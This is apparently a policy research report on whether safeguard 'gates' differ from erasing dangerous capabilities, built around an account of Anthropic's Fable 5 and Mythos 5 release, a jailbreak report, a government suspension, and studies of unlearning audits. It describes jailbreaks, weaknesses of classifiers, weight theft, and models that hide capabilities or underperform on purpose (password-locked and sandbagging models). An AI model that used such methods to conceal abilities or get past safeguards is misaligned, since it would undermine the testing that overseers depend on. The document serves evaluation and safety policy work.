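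The SAFE AI Act would be the most relevant to gates, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. A gate that protects the public may not restrict the developer's own staff, who can often use the unrestricted version. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

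According to Hashim and colleagues, the bills are about who decides whether a model is safe enough and what powers that decision-maker has. Whether a regulator could accept gated suppression would depend mostly on standards that nobody has written yet.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. If he is right, a developer could more easily keep offering a model whose gate the government distrusted.

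### The laboratories' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that describes when a model's capabilities become dangerous and what the company must do then. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the three companies' measures with those in the EU Code. The table covers the versions current in late 2025.

| Framework | What a dangerous capability requires | If others obtain the weights |
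|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse; trusted users may get a version with fewer | The policy relies on security to prevent theft |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, such as refusals that resist jailbreaks, monitoring, and access based on trust | OpenAI has applied its danger thresholds to open-weight models after hostile fine-tuning |
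| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A documented argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable | The framework calls for stronger security, since whoever holds the weights may be able to strip out the safeguards |

A company that serves its own model could follow any of these frameworks and still leave the capability in the weights. Anthropic's policy explicitly allows what amounts to gated suppression, in which the public gets one version and people the company trusts get a less restricted one.

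In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. It had filtered some hazardous material out of their training data. Before release, its researchers also fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned version stayed below the "High" level in OpenAI's framework, and the company went ahead with the release.

OpenAI asked what an attacker could get out of the weights, which is the right question for an open-weight release. It assessed an absolute level of danger, so its test corresponds to the minimum value for C(M), the effort needed to reach a dangerous level, and not to the ratio C(M)/C(F). The models passed because even the retrained version fell below OpenAI's threshold for danger. The result therefore offers little guidance on how a developer should treat a model with a dangerous capability that needs to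 be removed.

### One model behind two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The partners belong to Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the project by early June.

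Fable 5's gate works as follows:

1. A user sends a request to Fable 5.
2. Classifiers check the request and the model's output for signs of a potentially harmful task in cybersecurity.
3. If a classifier finds one, it stops Fable 5 from answering.
4. The system sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and tells the user.

Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic reroutes some biology requests in the same way. The company also trains Fable 5 itself to decline dangerous requests, and later analyses usage patterns for signs of misuse.

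Because blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, a user who triggers the gate by accident still gets an answer, and anyone can get whatever help Opus 4.8 is able and willing to give on blocked tasks. Opus 4.8 was far behind Mythos 5 in Anthropic's cyber tests, and the gate has to withhold roughly the difference in capability between the two models.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and writes that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". The two products share a model, so the claim about Fable 5 can be true only of the service. The underlying model still has the capability, and Anthropic attributes its absence from the product to the strength of the safeguards.

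### What the classifiers block

Most cybersecurity skills are useful to both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic doesn't try to block the whole subject. In a post after the redeployment, it divided requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block for now |
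| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic expects to keep blocking the second category until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate. A professional tester and a criminal may send the same request, and a classifier given only the text cannot tell them apart. Mythos 5 users are checked in advance to deal with this problem.

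The blocked requests in the third category form what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Because harmful requests are rare, a large margin can block many harmless requests for each harmful one. In a hypothetical example, 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the classifiers catch 99 of them but also block 2% of the harmless ones. They block nearly 20,000 harmless requests, or about 200 for every harmful one, so users may complain even though the gate is wrong about only a small percentage of requests.

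### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched off both models for everyone.

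Ten days earlier, a presidential order had created a scheme that gave the government early access to advanced models for up to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls an escalation. Export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose because a domestic criminal who got past the gate could do as much damage as a foreign one.

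The government explained little in public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Wingrove and Metz report that officials feared people could circumvent the guardrails. There is a reasonable argument for that fear, because Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's capabilities behind its gate, and a sufficiently good jailbreak would give any member of the public what Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. A jailbreak of a well-filtered model would expose much less.

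On 26 June the government allowed a small group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. For the next few days, nobody could use Fable 5, although it had more safeguards. Officials seem to have trusted the vetting of users more than they trusted the classifiers.

The order could take effect within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the model. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

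### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker little that was new. The report included several software vulnerabilities and code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

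Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but the government could check it by giving the same tasks to the other models. If the result is right, the Amazon report showed access to material inside the safety margin, but not to the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

Anthropic distinguishes such narrow jailbreaks from universal ones, which unblock a wide range of harmful tasks. Before the release, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thinks someone will probably find one eventually. It aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to develop and to detect successful attacks quickly, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate those attacks.

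This answers the particular report well but addresses the government's worry only partly. A minor jailbreak is weak evidence about what a better one would release, since the classifiers don't reduce the model's underlying capability. Thousands of hours of failed attacks are stronger evidence, but the testers had limited time, while the public can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

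It was never clear how strong the government wanted the guardrails to be. Anthropic understood the order to mean that one narrow jailbreak was enough to justify a recall, which would amount to demanding guardrails that nobody can bypass. It replied that probably no developer can currently achieve this, and that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". After the first restrictions were eased, Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was still unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

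Demanding perfect guardrails would be too strict for most capabilities, since people accept imperfect locks on many dangerous things. But it may be right for a capability that could kill millions. Because perfect guardrails are impossible, developers would then have a reason to withhold the model or remove the capability. The Amazon report was a poor case for settling this question because the material it exposed was so minor.

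### The new classifier

Anthropic trained another classifier with the government's help, and it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the company expects the model's information to be too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

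A 99% block rate can offer less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and someone who triggers the classifier dozens of times may lose their account. The protection therefore depends on monitoring as well as the classifier. The figure also covers only the technique in the report, so it does not measure how the gate performs against unreported methods.

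The repair made Fable 5 slightly less useful, because the new classifier more often flags harmless requests during ordinary programming. But Anthropic finished the work in under three weeks without training a new model. Such repairs are much harder for a developer that relies on filtering and discovers after training that the filter missed something.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informative, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds the results:

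- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about the technique?

If assessors find on the first question that attackers gain nothing, they stop scoring and give the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly, but they cannot lower it.

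Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

This scale is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less suitable for deciding whether a capability is safe to leave behind a gate. Each time another company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak gets a lower severity rating, even though the world has become more dangerous. The scale also rates one technique at a time and covers only prompting, not theft of the weights.

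According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak gave attackers no advantage over using other models. If so, it would probably have scored CJS-0, even though it led to a worldwide shutdown. The government might have disputed this. With a common scale, both sides could at least have seen where they disagreed, but a company with a stake in the score should not assign it.

### What the settlement accepted

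The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter described Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

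Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It promised to share information about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Neither list includes removing the capability. The government accepted a public product whose underlying model could still do everything Mythos 5 could, guarded by a gate that Anthropic openly described as imperfect. In return, it got testing, reporting and the ability to close the service again. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That approval did not require anyone to claim that the capability was gone.

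This makes the case a fairly good precedent for treating a gate as adequate protection on a closed service, but a poor one for counting a gate as removal, because neither side asked for removal. The dispute concerned people who send prompts, so it produced no public evidence about what an insider or a thief could do.

The case may also reflect politics as much as safety. Anthropic was already in a long dispute with the administration over military use of its models, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Without a published standard, it is hard to know whether another company with the same gate would have been treated the same way.

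### Releases after Fable 5

Other companies felt the effects before the settlement. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered its new model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners the government had approved, with a wider release to follow. This gate is much simpler than Fable 5's because it controls access to the whole model instead of relying on a classifier to recognise dangerous requests. It also denies everyone else the model's harmless uses, so a company is unlikely to keep it in place for long.

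The government's action evidently did not persuade Anthropic to stop releasing models in pairs, with a public version and a trusted version. It introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026. Anthropic does not rely on gates alone. With Opus 5, in July, it also avoided training the model on cyber tasks.

The standard that such products must meet is still not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This suggests that the scheme has become less voluntary in practice.

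In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

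## How could an inspector tell erasure from suppression?

An auditor cannot confirm removal from a low score on a hazard test such as WMDP, because the model may be suppressing its answers, or the treatment may have damaged it so badly that it can hardly answer. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model whose cybersecurity score fell to 26.8%, close to guessing. But the model also gave empty replies to 91 of 100 cybersecurity prompts, so its low score did not prove that the information was gone.

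### Models locked with a password

To learn whether testers can uncover a hidden ability, researchers need models known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a capable model, such as a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that programs well, to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker one-billion-parameter model when it did not. A tester who did not know the password would greatly underestimate what the model could do.

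The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions in MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a complete solution. Demonstrations in one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one subject could unlock subjects with different passwords. An inspector may therefore not need an example of every hazardous task.

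Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, the models ended up better than Llama but often far below their true ability. Adding more demonstrations did not help. This is a serious problem for inspecting the strongest models, because nobody may be able to write demonstrations as good as the answers those models could give.

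A tester who can recognise good answers but not write them can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful attempts. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded. In one version, the model produced 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. A model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would have about a 6% chance of producing at least one success in a round. The locked model that imitated the one-billion-weight model was so bad at mathematics that it produced few good solutions to learn from.

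Password locks may also be easier to undo than other kinds of hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking tiny models took two to four times as much data when the lock was trained in from the start rather than added later. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a tougher kind of test model, whose internal activity also changes when the password is missing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that underperform on purpose, warns that a model that underperforms because of its own goals may be harder to unlock than one with a password. That study had only ten test models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often an inspector would miss a hidden ability.

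### Eliciting a capability or teaching it

When a model improves during fine-tuning, the inspector has to decide whether the training brought out an old capability or taught a new one. Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing on others can settle this for independent facts, but not easily for skills. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model has to absorb:

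EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Here ℓ₁ is the model's error on the first training example just before training on it, ℓ₂ is the same for the second example, and so on. L is the finished model's average error on new examples. If the errors are in bits, EDL (excess description length) estimates how many bits of useful information went from the examples into the weights.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, which gives an error of 2 bits, and training on 100 examples brings both down to 0.5 bits. The first model stays at 2 bits for four examples and then drops to 0.5, so its EDL is 4 × 1.5 = 6 bits. The second improves evenly over all 100 examples, so its average excess is 0.75 bits and its EDL is 100 × 0.75 = 75 bits. The first model probably had the capability already and needed only a hint about when to use it.

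Experiments support this idea. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock much of a capability that a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny fraction of the model.

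EDL depends on the training method, so Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models. Learning the answer format can also look like a gain in capability, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. If training fails, the model learns nothing and EDL is close to zero, so an inspector could treat a low value as a sign of hidden capability only when performance has clearly improved.

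### A mathematical certificate of unlearning

Some researchers want to replace attacks with a proof. In certified unlearning, the developer adds carefully measured random noise to the model so that its weights reveal very little about whether it ever trained on the unwanted data. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a standard with two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For any set S of possible weights, it requires

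P(treated model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(comparison model is in S) + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. The comparison model comes from training without the unwanted data and then going through the same noisy procedure. Koloskova and colleagues set ε to 1 and δ to 0.00001. No outcome can then be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one model as for the other, apart from an allowance of one in 100,000.

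A certificate like this would be useful to a safety inspector because it also limits what anyone can achieve by retraining the model. If an attack on the comparison model had a 1% chance of reaching a dangerous level, the same attack on the treated model would have at most about a 2.7% chance. This limit would also apply to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

But Koloskova and colleagues mainly tested their method on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. On the larger one, reaching 50% accuracy after unlearning took 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. They expect difficulty with very large models, because the method adds noise to every weight, and the total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. A model with eight billion weights has 400,000 times as many as their larger classifier, so the same noise per weight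 would move it about 630 times as far.

Most other certificates rest on stricter mathematical assumptions, typically that the training problem is convex, so that training reaches the same solution wherever it starts. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) leaves open whether its assumptions hold for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Even a certificate that worked for a large model would cover only the documents on the developer's list, not a capability that the model could rebuild from other documents.

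### Why an inspector needs the training records

As forging shows, the finished weights cannot prove that a developer left out the hazardous data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a training log may not prove it either. The log records the model's weights at each step, the batch of examples used and the training settings. A verifier can rerun any step and check that it leads to the next set of weights, within a small tolerance for rounding.

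Each training step depends only on the average effect of a batch. A dishonest developer can therefore look for a batch that lacks the unwanted example but would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and log it in place of the real one. Every step still passes the check, although the developer never retrained the model. Faking a whole log would be very hard, but the developer already has the real one and needs to alter only the steps that used the unwanted data.

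Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can demonstrate at most that it followed a suitable procedure, and only if outsiders can examine that procedure. Hiding an entire library of virology papers in this way would probably be harder than hiding a few records, because the developer would have to find substitutes for many more training steps.

A forged training log does not prevent an inspector from detecting leftover hazardous knowledge, because the inspector can measure how much retraining the model needs to recover it, and forgery does not change that amount. But the measurement needs a control model trained on data filtered to remove hazardous text, and whether a model qualifies depends on its training history. A developer could make its treated model look better by comparing it with a "filtered" one secretly trained on hazardous text. Depositing the log with an outsider during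 training would prevent the developer from rewriting it later, though the developer could still make a false entry at the time.

### Opening the gate and looking inside

If the developer has declared a gate, the inspector can compare the model's hazard scores with the gate closed and open, much like the two assessments in the EU Code. Finding no difference is only weak evidence of erasure, because the model may have a second, undisclosed password.

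The inspector also has to know which model is producing the answers. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that developers prove unlearning by comparing the original model with the treated one. The treated model should give the unwanted answers a much lower probability than the original does, while the two agree on everything else. None of the eleven existing unlearning methods they tested did well on this audit, forgetting, general ability and privacy all at once. Their own system does much better, but it uses the original model to draft every reply and rejects drafts that the audit would flag. The system therefore still contains and uses the unwanted knowledge, and an inspector who saw only the audit score and the replies could mistake the filtering for removal.

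Probing a model's internals can reveal knowledge that its answers do not. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models to avoid certain concepts and found that the concepts were still easy to detect inside the models. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for traces of memorised passages after five published unlearning methods and other treatments. None of the treatments that changed only the model's behaviour removed these traces.

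Rupa and Andy also warn against relying on a probe's raw accuracy. In one case the accuracy fell below chance, which an auditor might have recorded as successful erasure, but the probe could still separate the two kinds of text. An inspector can reverse the answers of a probe that is usually wrong. A successful probe shows that some information remains, but not how much work an attacker would need to turn it into a capability. To measure that, the inspector has to retrain the model.

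### Tests that alter the model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that use only prompts with attacks that change the model's weights or internal activity. They applied eight unlearning methods at different strengths to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, producing 65 versions, and tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the untreated model and the best version from each of four methods.

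| Method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompts barely changed the score after circuit breaking, so an inspector who used only prompts would have judged the method a success. But fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but it had badly damaged the model, which scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the untreated model.

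Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are useful even for a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts. An inspector can test with a stronger attack than the model will face, just as engineers design a building to carry more than its expected load. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. That number fell to 60 when the UK AI Security Institute added prompt attacks that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. All the versions came from one fairly small model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

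A test can also be too strong. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) examines an attack that adds artificial words to the prompt and adjusts their numerical values until the model produces a chosen text. With one artificial word, the attack made a model produce 150 random characters that it could not have known, so the text came from the attack itself. A long enough fine-tuning run can likewise teach a hazardous subject to any capable model, so the inspector has to run the same test on a control.

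### A relearning ratio for three models

Researchers often report how many points a model gains during retraining. Xiao and colleagues point out that such gains are hard to compare when the models start from different scores. The relearning ratio C(M)/C(F) avoids this if the treated model and the filtered control have to reach the same target score s:

R(s) = C(M, s) / C(F, s).

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a related measure based on how quickly a model relearns.

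The numbers below are invented. Amounts of hazardous text are in millions of tokens, each test question has four options, and the inspector accepts a ratio of 0.8 or more.

| Model | Cost to reach 40% | R(40%) | Cost to reach 60% | R(60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered control | 100 | 1.00 | 400 | 1.00 |
| Gated: the developer withholds the token | 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Unlearned: treated after training | 30 | 0.30 | 360 | 0.90 |
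| Modular: the developer has deleted the module | 95 | 0.95 | 390 | 0.98 |

The gated model fails at both the 40% and 60% targets, and the modular model passes at both. The unlearned model fails at 40% but passes at 60%, perhaps because it has kept the basics of the subject and lost the advanced material. The right target is the score at which a model starts to give serious help with mass harm, if that score is known. If it isn't, the inspector should report the ratio at several targets, so that the developer cannot choose the most favourable one.

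The training budget matters as much. Suppose the inspector has only 20 million tokens per model. The gated model is exposed immediately, but the other two treated models and the control are all still below 40% when the budget runs out. The inspector knows only that each needs more than 20 million tokens, and so can't tell the unlearned model from the modular one. With 50 million tokens, the unlearned model reaches 40% after 30 million, while the control still falls short. The control therefore needs more than 50 million, so the unlearned model's ratio is below 30/50 = 0.6, and it fails. Before passing a model, an inspector has to keep training until the control reaches the target as well.

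Changing the control can reverse the verdict. Suppose the developer offers a different control, whose filter missed many hazardous documents, and this control reaches 40% after only 35 million tokens. The unlearned model's ratio rises from 0.30 to 30/35 ≈ 0.86, so the model passes without having changed. The inspector should therefore examine the control's filter and test the control for hazardous knowledge.

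A good ratio also does not show that relearning is expensive. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens and perhaps $100 of computing. At that rate, the control's 100 million tokens would cost about $33, plus the cost of finding the text. If 40% were a dangerous level, the modular model would pass the relative test and still be unsafe to publish.

### Access and cost at the largest scale

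To carry out this comparison, an inspector would need:

- the weights that actually serve users, with permission to fine-tune them;
- every gate and credential, and a signed statement that there are no others;
- the copy of the model from before the treatment;
- the filtered control and the records of its training;
- hazardous text for retraining, and separate questions that the developer has never used to tune the model.

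Retraining a model to test for suppression is dangerous because it can restore the hazardous capability. Inspectors could reduce the risk by running the tests on isolated machines at the developer's premises and destroying the retrained copies afterwards. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of attacks and measurements, which would help different inspectors get comparable results.

The retraining itself is affordable. If a model has a trillion weights, all used for every token, an attack that uses 300 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. A processor that does 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour would finish in 1,250 hours, for about $3,750. An inspector could try a hundred variations for about $375,000, not counting staff.

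The filtered control is the main expense. If the original training used 20 trillion tokens, training a second model on filtered data would cost about $250 million at the same prices. Few developers would pay that to support one claim. A cheaper approach is to train smaller pairs of treated and filtered models at several sizes, as Roland and colleagues did for GRAM, and extrapolate. That adds uncertainty, because nobody knows whether a treatment that works at five billion weights also works at a trillion. EDL might eventually help, since it doesn't need a control for every model, but researchers would first have to establish how many bits it normally takes to teach the capability.

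### When a pass goes out of date

A pass means a particular team failed to restore the capability with few resources, using the methods it tried. This is informative only if the team was about as able as the people it represented. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes part of this judgement as comparing labour and skills. Two auditors working for a week cannot represent a state laboratory, or thousands of hobbyists who can work on a published model for years.

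Better training methods affect the two parts of the test differently. If a new technique halved the number of tokens every model needs to learn virology, the unlearned model in the example would need 180 million tokens to reach 60% and the control would need 200 million. The ratio would stay at 0.90, but both models could fall below the required minimum number of tokens. A technique that specifically revives suppressed knowledge would be worse for the developer's claim. If it reduced the unlearned model's requirement to 36 million tokens and left the control's at 400 million, the ratio would fall to 0.09. This would show that the knowledge had been suppressed all along and that the first inspection had missed it.

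An inspector can prepare for better attacks by keeping the control, the retraining text and the unused questions in secure storage. Repeating the comparison when someone publishes such an attack would then cost thousands of dollars instead of hundreds of millions.

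## What are the best arguments for and against accepting a gate?

Inspectors can measure how hard a capability is to restore, but someone still has to decide whether a gate is good enough. Accepting a gate can mean letting a developer release a gated model, or letting the developer report the capability as removed. Many arguments about gates apply to only one of these decisions.

### Theft of the weights

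The most serious objection to gates starts from what a thief could do:

1. Someone may steal or leak a model's weights.
2. Whoever holds the weights can get past a gate with little effort.
3. Restoring an erased capability would take much more effort.
4. A standard should therefore require erasure.

The main evidence on theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including security staff at leading AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. One method needs only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

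| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

The leading laboratories seem to be at about SL3. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts them broadly at SL3. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders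 and advanced state hackers.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). But the Institute for Security and Technology expects in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the present path, AI will be automating AI research before any laboratory achieves SL5.

Even so, few thefts are on record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. RAND counts at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of leading models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years. AI also makes break-ins easier. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes how the security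 firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during a test, though private code is not the same as weights.

Someone who stole the model could get past the gate. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version.

How much erasure would help depends on the thief. Let q be the chance of a theft while the capability is still dangerous, g the share of thieves who could use a gated copy, and e the share who could restore an erased one. Erasure then lowers the chance of a harmful theft by

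q(g − e).

Suppose q is 10% and every thief could open the gate. If only a fifth of thieves could restore an erased capability (e = 0.2), erasure lowers the risk by 8 percentage points. If the likely thief is a state with its own virologists, e might be 0.9, and erasure lowers the risk by only 1 point. The people most able to steal well-guarded weights may also be the most able to restore what was erased. Erasure helps much more if the thief posts the weights online for amateurs to use.

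A developer may reply that the answer to theft is better security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 companies' policies, lists weight security separately from safeguards on use. But security is a gated model's only real defence against a thief, because the gate stops working once security fails. RAND also thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

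The objection also applies to any complete copy of the model that a developer keeps for approved users after erasing the capability from its public model. But the developer could run that copy on a few isolated machines, while a popular public service needs many connected ones.

### A gate needs to fail only once

1. Attackers can keep trying to get past a gate.
2. One success gives them the capability.
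3. Erasure leaves nothing for a lucky attempt to release.
4. A standard should therefore require erasure.

Stephen Casper makes a broader version of this argument in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023). Jailbreaks kept bringing out abilities that developers had tried to suppress, and in one study fine-tuning on ten examples undid a model's safety training. Casper wants models in high-stakes settings to know only what their work requires. Removing a capability also protects against unforeseen failures, which a gate built for known attacks may not do.

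Restricted access has already failed in one publicly reported case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and limited access to over 40 companies. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that outsiders gained access the same day through a vendor's systems. According to Fortune (2026), they were a handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for a contractor. Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence the access extended beyond the vendor's systems.

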